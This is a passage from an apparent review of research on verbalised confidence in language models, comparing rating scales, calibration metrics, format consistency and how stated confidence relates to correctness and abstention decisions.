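|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 |

Dai and Wang measure the variety of replies by their entropy. This would be 1 bit for a yes/no field if both values were equally common, and 6.66 bits for a 0–100 field if all 101 values were. They report entropies from 0.95 bits (Gemini) to 1.88 bits (LLaMA-4-Maverick), which look too low. On MMLU, Gemini gave one value 66.1% of the time and its three most common values 91.5% of the time, which implies at least 1.43 bits, but the paper reports 0.98. Even so, Gemini's 101-value field had only about as much variety as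 a field with three equally common values.

The values each model used most were also too high. GPT-5.2 was right in 85% of the cases where it wrote 95, and Gemini in 79% of those where it wrote 100.

### Whether 0–20 is better than 0–100

The researchers repeated the test on four shorter scales, adding a seventh model, Llama-3-8B. Their main measure is meta-d′, the separation measure from signal detection theory, which they estimate from the confidence ratings. They also divide it by a reference value to allow for differences in difficulty. The table gives their averages over seven models for these two measures, and the average ECE over the six main models. The last two columns show which replies count as "high confidence" under each of the two cuts that they name, 0.9 and 0.95:

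| Scale | meta-d′ | Ratio | ECE | High if above 0.9 | High if above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.34 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 5 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 1.45 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 10 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 1.59 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 19–20 | 20 |
| 0–50 | 1.49 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 46–50 | 48–50 |
| 0–100 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 91–100 | 96–100 |

Every model had a higher ratio on 0–20 than on 0–100, with gains of 0.03 to 0.08, so Dai and Wang recommend the 0–20 scale. Models may favor round numbers less on that scale, where 95% is written as 19. On MMLU, the share of GPT-5.2's replies that were multiples of five fell from 94.2% on 0–100 to 61.3% on 0–20. Resolution can't explain the gains, because the multiples of five from 0 to 100 already make up a 21-value scale.

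The comparison is in doubt, however, because the researchers reduced each rating to high or low before calculating meta-d′. On the 0–5 scale, only a 5 counts as high, so a 4 counts the same as a 0. On the 0–10 scale, a 9 counts as low. On the 0–100 scale, GPT-5.2's most common reply, 95, is high under one cut and low under the other. The experiment therefore compares five binary fields with different thresholds. In theory, meta-d′ does not depend on the threshold, but only if its bell-curve assumptions hold. The choice of cut may explain part of the poor result for the coarse scales. A measure that uses all the levels, such as AUROC, would have been a fairer test.

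ECE, which does not depend on the cut, is also lower on the 0–20 scale. But with so few distinct confidence values, ECE depends on how the evaluator groups the answers. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, groups of equal width give an ECE of 0.082 on the 0–100 scale and 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. With groups of equal size, the difference almost disappears, at 0.051 and 0.048. The same happens with LLaMA-4-Maverick, where the gap shrinks from 0.033 to 0.003.

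Dai and Wang did check whether their result holds under other changes. The gain in the ratio on MMLU was the same at three settings of sampling randomness (0.03 for GPT-5.2 and 0.07 for LLaMA-4-Maverick). For GPT-5.2, it also stayed at 0.03 when they prompted the model to act as a calibrated forecaster or swapped the meanings of the endpoints. All these checks use the same meta-d′ calculation, so they don't address the problem with the cut.

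Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. On each dataset, Gemini's answers marked 100 were at most five points more accurate than its answers overall. Because about two thirds of its answers were marked 100, its AUROC could not exceed about 0.65 on any dataset, however the rest were ranked, yet the paper reports an average of 0.79. The paper also reports 78% accuracy for GPT-5.2 on GSM8K, whereas Xie and colleagues got 92.5% from a model with 4 billion parameters. Other researchers have found similar clustering, but the advantage of the 0–20 scale needs replication. The experiment did not include a yes/no field or an open-ended task, so it cannot show how much a yes/no field loses or whether the scales would rank the same way for longer answers.

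### Whether models adapt to the range

If a model treats the field as a scale, it should spread its replies differently when the endpoints change. Dai and Wang kept the top at 100 and raised the bottom to 20, 40 and then 60, telling the models each time that the bottom value meant no confidence. With the bottom at 60, the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's replies covered only 3.1% of the available range, down from 7.8% on the ordinary scale. Qwen3-30B's meta-d′ ratio fell from 0.62 to 0.43, and GPT-5.2's from 0.92 to 0.69.

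The cut between high and low confidence also makes these ratios harder to interpret. On a 60–100 scale, a reply of 95 converts to 0.875 and counts as low, so a model that kept writing 95 would get a different meta-d′ even if its judgement had not changed. The narrow spread of replies is clearer evidence that the models did not adapt to the scale.

Irregular ranges reduced models' use of round numbers but did not eliminate it. On a 0–73 scale, 71% to 83% of replies were multiples of five, compared with 89% to 97% on 0–100. On a 3–38 scale, where about a fifth of the permitted values are multiples of five, they still made up 58% to 68% of replies. Models also broke the instructions more often on this scale, with 8.6% to 21.2% of replies falling well outside the range. Even lowering the top from 100 to 97 reduced every model's ratio by 0.02. Choosing an unusual scale to discourage round numbers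 may therefore produce worse data.

### What ties do to the scores

When confidence scores cluster on a few values, many answers are tied, and some popular metrics handle ties badly. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sort texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews, and state their confidence from 0 to 100. On 872 film reviews, Qwen used eight different values and gave 95 in more than half of its replies.

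A user might want to reject the least confident answers until the rest are 98% accurate. With Qwen's ratings, rejecting 23.6% of the answers leaves the rest 97.9% accurate, and the next available threshold rejects 39.7% and leaves the rest 98.7% accurate. Merdjanovska and colleagues present this jump as a practical drawback of sparse ratings. It is a problem for users who can only move the threshold, but a user who rejected some of the answers tied at the next rating at random could expect to reach 98% after rejecting about 26% in total.

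The metric they examine plots accuracy against the share of answers rejected and takes the area under the curve. A sparse set of ratings gives only a few points on this curve, and the evaluator has to decide how to join them. Straight lines assume that accuracy improves steadily between thresholds, while steps assume that it stays flat until the next one. Averaged over four datasets, this choice nearly reverses the ranking of five confidence measures for Qwen:

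| Confidence measure | Area with straight lines | Area with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four answers | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) |
| One stated confidence | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) |
| Stated confidence in the better of two guesses | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) |

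Much of the distortion comes from the end of the curve, where accuracy is set by convention to 100% when the user rejects every answer. Drawing a straight line to that point credits a measure with steady improvement within its most confident group, even though it gives all those answers the same score. Agreement among four answers can take only four values, so its top group is likely to be large, and its result drops the most when the evaluator switches from straight lines to steps. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend steps for all such comparisons. Steps slightly understate performance between ordinary thresholds, where rejecting answers at random would do better, but they avoid the much larger error at the end.

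The researchers also tried to break the ties using the probabilities the model assigned to possible digits. If a model writes 95, it may have given the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the second an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0. The expected first digit is 8.7 and the expected second digit is 4, so the weighted confidence is 87 + 4 = 91. This approximation treats the two digits as independent. On the film reviews, the number of distinct confidence values rose from 8 to 630, and the user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers.

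Averaged over the four datasets, the area with steps rose from 0.713 to 0.736. Some of that gain comes from having fewer ties, which the steps penalise. AUROC, which gives half credit for ties, rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE hardly changed. The method takes no more computation than asking for one stated confidence, but it needs token probabilities, which the researchers could not get for Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service.

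They also replaced the 0–100 scale with 0–9. The area with steps was 0.716 for Qwen and 0.773 for Claude, compared with 0.713 and 0.771 on the longer scale, so ten values worked about as well as 101 in this test. Dai and Wang similarly found almost the same average ratio for 0–10 and 0–100.

### Labels, ranges and raw numbers

The levels can be labels instead of numbers. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, used ten labels, each tied to a range of probabilities. They compared six reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, with ordinary models built from the same base models. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning models did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC. The reasoning models were still better calibrated when the researchers switched to labels without numbers or to raw probabilities without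 ranges, but this does not establish that the formats are equally good.

One of their experiments comes close to comparing two levels with ten. They took the reasoning that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had written for trivia questions, removed expressions of doubt such as "I think" and "maybe", and had the model state its confidence again. It then reported almost nothing but 95% or 65%. These two levels separated right answers from wrong ones better than the earlier, more varied ratings (AUROC rose from 0.782 to 0.837), but they were less well calibrated (ECE worsened from 0.042 to 0.109). The Brier score barely changed (0.157 to 0.154). The experiment changed the reasoning and kept the ten-level field, so it does not isolate the effect of the number of levels, but it does show that a wider spread of ratings need not mean better discrimination.

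Two levels can also make a model's confidence reports look more reliable than they are. On multiple-choice questions, Yoon and colleagues found that ordinary models tended to report 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options. When it was missing, they tended to pick the closest option and report 85%. On one set of mathematics questions, this helped the ordinary GLM-4 model reach an AUROC of 0.681, compared with 0.633 for its reasoning counterpart. The model could detect its mistake because its answer was missing from the options, a clue that an open question would not provide.

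### Confidence in every option

More levels make a single rating finer, but some kinds of uncertainty need more than one rating. A model that reports 40% confidence in option B may be torn between B and C, or it may find none of the options convincing. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, gave models multiple-choice questions about images and asked for a separate probability for every option. The figures do not have to add up to 100%, so a model can report several plausible options or none:

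| What the model reports | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clear favourite | 5% | 85% | 5% | 5% |
| Several plausible options | 10% | 70% | 65% | 5% |
| No plausible option | 10% | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Once the evaluator scales the options' token probabilities to add up to 1, those probabilities cannot reflect all of these distinctions. Four equally good options would get 25% each, and so would four equally bad ones.

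The extra freedom makes the figures harder to interpret. If every question has exactly one right option, calibrated figures must add up to 100% on average. A model that regularly gives low figures to all four options is therefore miscalibrated, even if the low figures indicate that it does not recognise anything in the picture. The "no plausible option" pattern is easier to interpret when the right answer may be missing from the list, and the "several plausible options" pattern is easier to interpret when more than one option may be correct.

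Dang and colleagues' method for predicting whether an answer is right uses the stated confidence in the chosen option and ignores the stated confidence in the others. Some evidence suggests that asking about alternatives improves even the confidence figure for the chosen option. When Merdjanovska and colleagues asked for two guesses with a confidence for each, the AUROC for the better guess was 0.689 for Qwen and 0.710 for Claude, compared with 0.661 and 0.691 when they asked for only one. ECE fell from 0.235 to 0.202 for Qwen and from 0.184 to 0.131 for Claude. To test the other figures as well, an evaluator could treat each option as a separate claim and calculate a Brier score for it. In the table's second row, if C is the right answer, the 70% for B adds 0.49 and the 65% for C adds about 0.12, so the model gets credit for rating C as likely.

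## The same uncertainty reported in different formats

If a model has a single estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, its reports should be compatible across formats. An evaluator can check this by repeating each question with only the confidence field changed and comparing the reports.

A reliable reporter can report the same belief differently in different formats. For example, a reporter whose beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 might report each one in three ways: as a 0–100 rating, as one of five labels that each cover a fifth of the scale, and by answering or passing. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2 and a pass earns 0, it should pass whenever its belief is below 2/3. A belief of 0.62 therefore produces a rating of 62, the fourth label and a pass, while a belief of 0.78 produces a rating of 78, the same label and an answer. The coarser formats lose some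 distinctions between beliefs but never reverse their order.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two formats order the questions. It is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated orders. For this reporter, the correlation would be 0.98 between ratings and labels, 0.82 between ratings and answer-or-pass decisions, and 0.80 between labels and decisions.

A model that reports its uncertainty reliably could still give reports that differ between formats in other ways. "Fairly confident" has no fixed numerical value, so one model might use it for 70% and another for 85%. A rating might also change if a second request gives the model more room to reason, or if the model answers afresh each time and reaches a different answer. None of these reasons would justify giving a rating of 95 and then declining to answer when the confidence threshold for answering is 2/3.

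### Three formats, little agreement

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) makes this comparison on five open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model got 500 questions from each of six sets. Three sets tested factual recall (well-known subjects, obscure subjects, and SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard short questions), and three tested mathematics (school problems and two levels of competition problems). The models reported their confidence as a 0–100 rating, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and by answering or passing under the +1/−2/0 rule. Before the experiment, the researchers set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 for every pair of formats.

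| Formats compared | Reliable reporter in the example | Minimum set in advance | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 rating and five labels | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.126 |
| 0–100 rating and answer-or-pass | 0.82 | 0.60 | −0.069 |
| Five labels and answer-or-pass | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.247 |

The models gave ratings of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet they passed on 26.8% of those questions. If they had acted on their ratings, they would have answered all of them. The mismatch does not show whether the ratings or the passes misreported the models' uncertainty. Some passes may have happened because the models handled the payoffs badly, as much larger models also do.

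The ratings were crowded near the top of the scale, which limited how high their correlations could go. If we reduce the ratings to two values, 90 or above and below 90, the correlation between ratings and decisions would be only about 0.5 even if the models had passed on every question they rated below 90. The true limit is somewhat higher because ratings of 90, 95 and 100 do differ, but 0.60 may have been a demanding target for ratings and decisions. This crowding does not explain why their correlation was slightly below zero, which means that higher ratings went with slightly more passes. It also does not explain the weak correlation between labels and decisions, which doesn't involve the 0–100 ratings.

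A more serious limitation is that all five models are small, belong to one family and are well behind current systems. One was a base model without chat training, and it used almost no labels except "certain" and "no idea". Ghosh and colleagues report one correlation for each pair of formats, so readers cannot tell whether the 7-billion-parameter models were more consistent than the smallest one. Newer models were more consistent in a milder test, where few ratings crossed the threshold when Meyer and colleagues reworded their request.

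### How a low ECE can hide a weak field

Ghosh and colleagues also compared confidence with correctness, using a standard way of splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, an evaluator groups the answers by stated confidence. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated confidence and its accuracy, so despite the name, lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is high when the groups differ widely in accuracy. Uncertainty equals a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy, so it is the same for every confidence measure applied to the same answers.

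Models A and B from the earlier example both divide their 1,000 answers into a group of 700 with 85% accuracy and a group of 300 with 35%, so both have a resolution of 0.7 × 0.15² + 0.3 × 0.35² = 0.0525. Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Model A's beliefs match its accuracy, so its reliability term is 0 and its Brier score is 0.1575. Model B overestimates its accuracy by 14 points in both groups, which adds 0.0196 to the reliability term and raises the Brier score to 0.1771. A model that stated 70% for every answer would have a reliability term of 0, a resolution of 0 and a Brier score of 0.21. ECE cannot distinguish that model from model A, because both score zero.

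Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern on 842 questions for which they had three measures. The models got 28% of these questions right.

| Confidence measure | ECE | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-label field | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Classifier on activations | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

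The five-label field had the lowest ECE and the worst Brier score. Agreement among repeated answers had twice the ECE, but it separated right answers from wrong ones so much better that it had the best Brier score.

The field's low ECE is partly a result of recalibration. The researchers converted the labels to probabilities and recalibrated them on separate questions, which pulls an uninformative field towards the average accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, the recalibrated confidence never exceeded 50%. The raw 0–100 ratings, mostly 90 or higher, would have looked extremely overconfident on questions this hard. Recalibrating each combination separately may also have inflated the field's resolution. Even a model that always chose the same label would get different probabilities on easy and hard question sets, which would raise its measured resolution although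 its labels didn't distinguish between them.

Even without recalibration, a nearly constant field can have a low ECE, as GPT-4's did on school mathematics. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) asked a 2-billion-parameter model to identify food in photographs, some of which Ferdous had blurred, compressed or darkened. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. In most conditions its ECE was low, between about 0.02 and 0.12, because the photographs were easy enough for its accuracy to be high too. On the darkest photographs its average confidence was still 87%, but its accuracy fell to 22% and its ECE rose to 0.650.

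### Logic stories with a known right report

When two formats disagree about a trivia question, an evaluator doesn't know how uncertain the model ought to be. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) avoids this problem by using short logic stories. In one story, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case, and the model is asked whether it is in the yellow one. If the story rules out the white and black cases, the answer is certainly yes. If it rules out only the black case, the answer can't be determined.

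The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, 150 stories with a certain answer and 300 without one. They turned off its extended reasoning and tested three ways of expressing uncertainty. The model expressed certainty consistently when the story justified it, but it often did so when the story didn't:

| Format | What counted as uncertain | Wrongly certain |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence such as "The stamp …" | Hedging words such as "might" | 14% |
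| Answering, with "I don't know" allowed | "I don't know" | 27% |
| Confidence score from 1 to 5 | Any score below 5 | 80% |

The sentence completions show that this model could usually recognise missing evidence, but someone who tested it only with the 1–5 score would conclude that it hardly could. The cut-off doesn't explain the gap, since even a 4 counted as uncertain. The 14% excludes 61 replies that listed the possible locations or repeated the clues. Counting those as not wrongly certain would lower the figure to 11%.

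A flaw in the 1–5 format could account for some of the difference. The instructions ask how confident the model is in "the answer", but the reply begins with "Confidence", so the model never writes an answer. A model that had concluded "it is impossible to tell" could reasonably give that conclusion a 5. Asking for the answer first, or for the probability that the stamp is in the yellow case, would remove the ambiguity.

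Mazzaccara and colleagues then examined the model's internal activity with a transcoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many separate features, each of which responds to a particular pattern. They selected 20 features that were more active in the uncertain stories and that pushed the model towards words such as "might" and "could". When they suppressed these features in stories the model had handled correctly, the share of replies that expressed uncertainty fell from 99% to zero. Suppressing random features had no such effect. Suppressing the 20 features most associated with certainty didn't stop the model from expressing certainty. The researchers conclude that the model expresses certainty by default unless a small group of features overrides it.

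They also tried strengthening the 20 uncertainty features in the cases where the model had been wrongly certain:

| Format | Errors | Corrected by the stronger features |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging words | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| 1–5 score | 241 | 1 |

The researchers chose the features for their effect on "might" and "could", but strengthening them also produced "I don't know", so the features carry some general information about uncertainty. This hardly changed the score. In the cases with a wrong 5, the model had given the token "5" an average probability of 95%, and the intervention was too weak to overcome that. Choosing features this way favours hedging words in the comparison, and a different set might change the score. The researchers also strengthened the features only where the model had made an error, so the experiment does not show whether the same change would make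 the model hedge when the answer is certain.

### Rewording the request

Changes much smaller than a new format can also alter stated confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) placed short critical, approving or irrelevant remarks before the questions. All three kinds raised the stated confidence of three open models and weakened its correlation with the models' token probabilities. If the confidence reports were reliable, an irrelevant remark would not raise them.

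Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared two requests for a number. One asked for a decimal between 0 and 1, and the other for a percentage. The table shows how far average confidence exceeded accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions with up to ten options each:

| Model | Excess with decimal request | Excess with percentage request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 78 points | 77 points |
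| Mistral 7B | 71 points | 70 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67 points | 65 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 61 points | 70 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 points | 32 points |

All five models were heavily overconfident with both requests, so that conclusion does not depend on the wording. The size of the overconfidence is less certain, because Llama's lower figure comes from only one of three versions of the question prompt. Too many of its percentage replies to the other two contained no usable number.

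*I-CALM* (2026) found more stability when it reworded a prompt in four ways for GPT-4o mini and varied the format of the confidence report. On questions about obscure and popular subjects, the Brier score and the correlation between stated confidence and correctness stayed about the same throughout. Both measures are calculated across all the questions, so they could stay the same even if the ratings of individual questions moved up and down. Ghosh and colleagues' question-by-question comparison is a stricter test.

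Some evidence also suggests that differently worded requests share a common mechanism. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified the components of a 3-billion-parameter model that contributed most to inflated confidence. Three rewordings of the confidence question each shared three or four of the top five components with the original wording, and six to eight of the top ten. The effect's strength varied about threefold between wordings.

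The most stable confidence measure is not necessarily the most useful one, since a model that always states 95% is perfectly stable. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, therefore measured three further properties alongside calibration and discrimination. Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence when the wording of the prompt changes and the answer keeps its meaning. Stability is the same calculation when the prompt stays fixed and the model words the same answer in different ways. Sensitivity measures how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. These are averages for 11 models on questions about popular and obscure subjects:

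| Confidence measure | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Probability of "true" when judging the answer | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Classifier that reads only the question | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence was the most robust of these four but had the lowest AUROC. It barely changed when the model gave a different answer to the same question. The classifier that takes only the question as input gives every answer to that question the same score, yet its AUROC was 0.82, because question difficulty alone predicts many errors. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues showed that an estimator given each question's exact difficulty, but not the answer, would reach an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01, even though it could not help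 choose between two answers to the same question.

A robustness of 0.98 corresponds to an average standard deviation of about 2 points on a 0–100 scale. Xia and colleagues reworded only the instruction to answer, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". Rewording the request for confidence itself might change the ratings more.

### Whose answer, and where the field stands

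*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented models with the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as part of the user's question. Models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. Some difference could be legitimate, because a model that reports its confidence reliably might treat the source of an answer as evidence. The difference would be hard to justify when the model has all the information it needs to judge the answer itself.

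In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) put a supplied answer where the model's own would normally go, without attributing it to anyone, and had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters write only the probability. On trivia questions with several accepted answers, the models gave the main reference answer 11.4 points more confidence than the first listed alternative, although both were correct. The main reference answer was usually closer to what the model would have written. A model that reports its uncertainty reliably would rate both answers equally if it recognised both, but it would have reason to be less sure of the alternative if it didn't recognise it.

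The models were only slightly more confident in correct answers than in plausible wrong ones. On average, a correct reference answer got 5.6 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question, but it got less in 22% of pairs and the same in 46%. The models did detect absurd answers, giving an average confidence of only 18% to answers taken from completely different questions. When a model had been wrong, its own wrong answer got 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. Since the models were not told who had written the supplied answers, this preference may reflect their beliefs about the question rather than a bias toward their own answers.

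A threshold that works for a model's own answers may not work when evaluators use the model to check answers from elsewhere. A test should state the exact wording of the answer and where it came from.

The position of the confidence field could matter as well. If the field comes before the answer, the model has to rate an answer it has not yet written. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, numbered the fields in a structured reply so that the model would write a short justification, then its judgement of a student's work, then its confidence. With this order, AUROC ranged from 0.678 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which used only three confidence values, to 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so putting the field last does not guarantee useful ratings. Burleigh did not try other positions and notes that the results might not carry over to them. Answering first is the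 sensible default, but a direct test of position would have to move only the confidence field.

Kim and Kang tested this for token probabilities. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they computed its token probabilities. After a bare question, the token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, their average AUROC rose to 0.757. Changing the instructions made a large difference, but moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the reply made little. A claim that stated confidence is better or worse than token probabilities therefore means little unless the evaluator reports the full prompt.

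### Missing and unusable fields

Sometimes the model does not fill in the field. Karmakar and Chatterjee had Mistral 7B classify 500 film reviews with each of several prompts, then asked for its confidence with the same follow-up message each time. With one version of the classification prompt, only one reply in 500 (0.2%) contained a usable number. With three other versions, between 94% and 99% did. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the lowest rate from 0.2% to 32.4%.

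An average over prompts would hide this failure, so Karmakar and Chatterjee report the share of usable replies separately for each model, dataset and prompt, and omit calibration results when that share is below 80%. Other models have failed to produce a number at all. Ferdous tried three prompts on a second small vision model, and only one of five pilot attempts gave a usable confidence rating. Five attempts are too few to estimate a rate, but they were enough to rule out testing that model's stated confidence.

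Missing ratings distort the results most when they are not random. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, so it is overconfident by 20 points. If the ratings for 20 of the wrong answers are missing, the remaining 80 answers include all 70 right ones. Their accuracy is 87.5%, and the measured overconfidence falls to 2.5 points. A length limit can cause selective gaps like this. In Kim and Kang's experiment, one model lost about 10% of its replies on a set of misleading questions, often because a long answer used up the 32-token limit before the model reached the probability.

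A "not applicable" option creates a similar problem, and it affects larger models too. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) had six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, write code to predict risks to children. The code needed to account for past interventions that had influenced the outcomes in the data. The researchers then asked each model how confident it was that its choice of training data avoided the resulting distortion, once as a percentage and once as a category from "very confident" to "not at all confident". Both versions let the model answer "N/A" if its code did not try to address the distortion.

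In 331 of 1,260 cases, the model replied "N/A" to the percentage question but chose a category in the other format. The reverse happened four times. In another 36 cases, the model chose both "not at all confident" and "N/A". The "N/A" option had different wording in the two questions, so the numerical scale may not have caused the mismatches. A model that reports its uncertainty reliably could also treat "not at all confident" and "N/A" as nearly equivalent, in which case some of the 331 mismatches would not indicate unreliable reporting.

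How an evaluator handles "N/A" replies would affect the results. On the percentage question, the models replied "N/A" for 306 of the 410 pieces of code that failed to deal with the problem, and for 104 of the 830 that succeeded. Treating "N/A" as a "no" and any percentage as a "yes" would give a binary field with an AUROC of 0.81. An evaluator who instead discarded the "N/A" replies as missing data would lose most of that information, and the success rate among the remaining pieces of code would be 87%, compared with 67% for the full set.

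## What stated confidence tracks: behaviour, internal signals and training

A confidence field can separate right answers from wrong ones for several reasons. The model may be estimating its chance of being right, as the evaluator intends. But its entry could also reflect how willing it is to stand by the answer, how consistently it would repeat it, or a number it learned in training to give for that kind of question. These usually correlate, so a good AUROC doesn't show which one the field measures. Researchers have tried to distinguish them by comparing the field with the model's later decisions, and by training models to fill it in better and testing what they learned.

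### Confidence and the decision to commit

Kumaran tested whether stated confidence predicts what a model will do with an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The model answers a question and then, in a separate request, rates its confidence in the answer. It hasn't yet been told that it will have to make a decision. Later it sees the question and its answer again, without the rating, and either commits, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstains, which replaces the answer with "I don't know".

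Four models took this test without extended reasoning, on factual questions with four options (from SimpleQA) and science questions with ten (from MMLU-Pro). They rated their confidence once with ten labels and once from 0 to 100. For comparison, Kumaran also recorded the probability each model gave to the option it chose, rescaled to improve its calibration. The main measure is simple:

decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

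The AUROC for abstention is the chance that a randomly chosen answer the model committed to received higher confidence than a randomly chosen answer it withheld. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, the labels had an AUROC of 0.71 for abstention and 0.59 for correctness, a gap of +0.12.

| Questions | Model | Gap for ten labels | Gap for 0–100 rating | Gap for token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
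| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 31B | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 3 235B | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 31B | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 235B | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

The labels had a positive gap every time, from +0.05 to +0.26, while the gaps for token probabilities ranged from −0.06 to +0.14 and were mostly close to zero. The labels have a larger gap mainly because they are worse at identifying errors, not because they are unusually good at predicting decisions. Averaged over the eight rows, labels and token probabilities predicted abstention about equally well (AUROC of roughly 0.74 and 0.73), but the labels were worse at predicting correctness (0.59, compared with 0.71 for token probabilities).

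The pattern held when Kumaran changed the prompt. The standard instructions warned the models that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Without this warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the median gap for the labels went only from +0.13 to +0.16.

Four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 Think, gave similar results on four sets of questions. The labels had a positive gap in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. These models had access to their own written reasoning both when they rated an answer and when they decided what to do with it, which may have made their ratings and decisions more consistent.

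Unlike Kumaran, Ghosh and colleagues found almost no relation between 0–100 ratings and decisions to pass. The models they tested were much smaller and had to apply a payoff rule, whereas Kumaran's models judged the same fixed answer twice.

### Whether a threshold explains the gap

A positive gap does not by itself show that the field measures anything other than correctness. The reliable reporter from the previous section has perfectly calibrated beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 1. Its ratings have an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83, for correctness, because an answer it rates 0.7 is still wrong 30% of the time. If it commits whenever its belief exceeds some threshold, its ratings predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The gap is +0.17, larger than the median Kumaran found for labels in the models without extended reasoning, even though the ratings are the best possible estimates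 of correctness.

Kumaran answers this objection with a residual analysis. For each model and set of questions, Kumaran fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token probability, then subtracts the prediction to leave the part of stated confidence that token probability doesn't account for. Kumaran argues that this remainder should predict nothing if stated confidence is just a noisy estimate of correctness, but should predict the decision and not correctness if stated confidence also contains a separate willingness to commit.

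After Kumaran removed token probabilities from the stated confidence labels, the remainder predicted abstention in all eight combinations (median AUROC 0.64) but did no better than chance at predicting correctness (median 0.49). When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from the token probabilities, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

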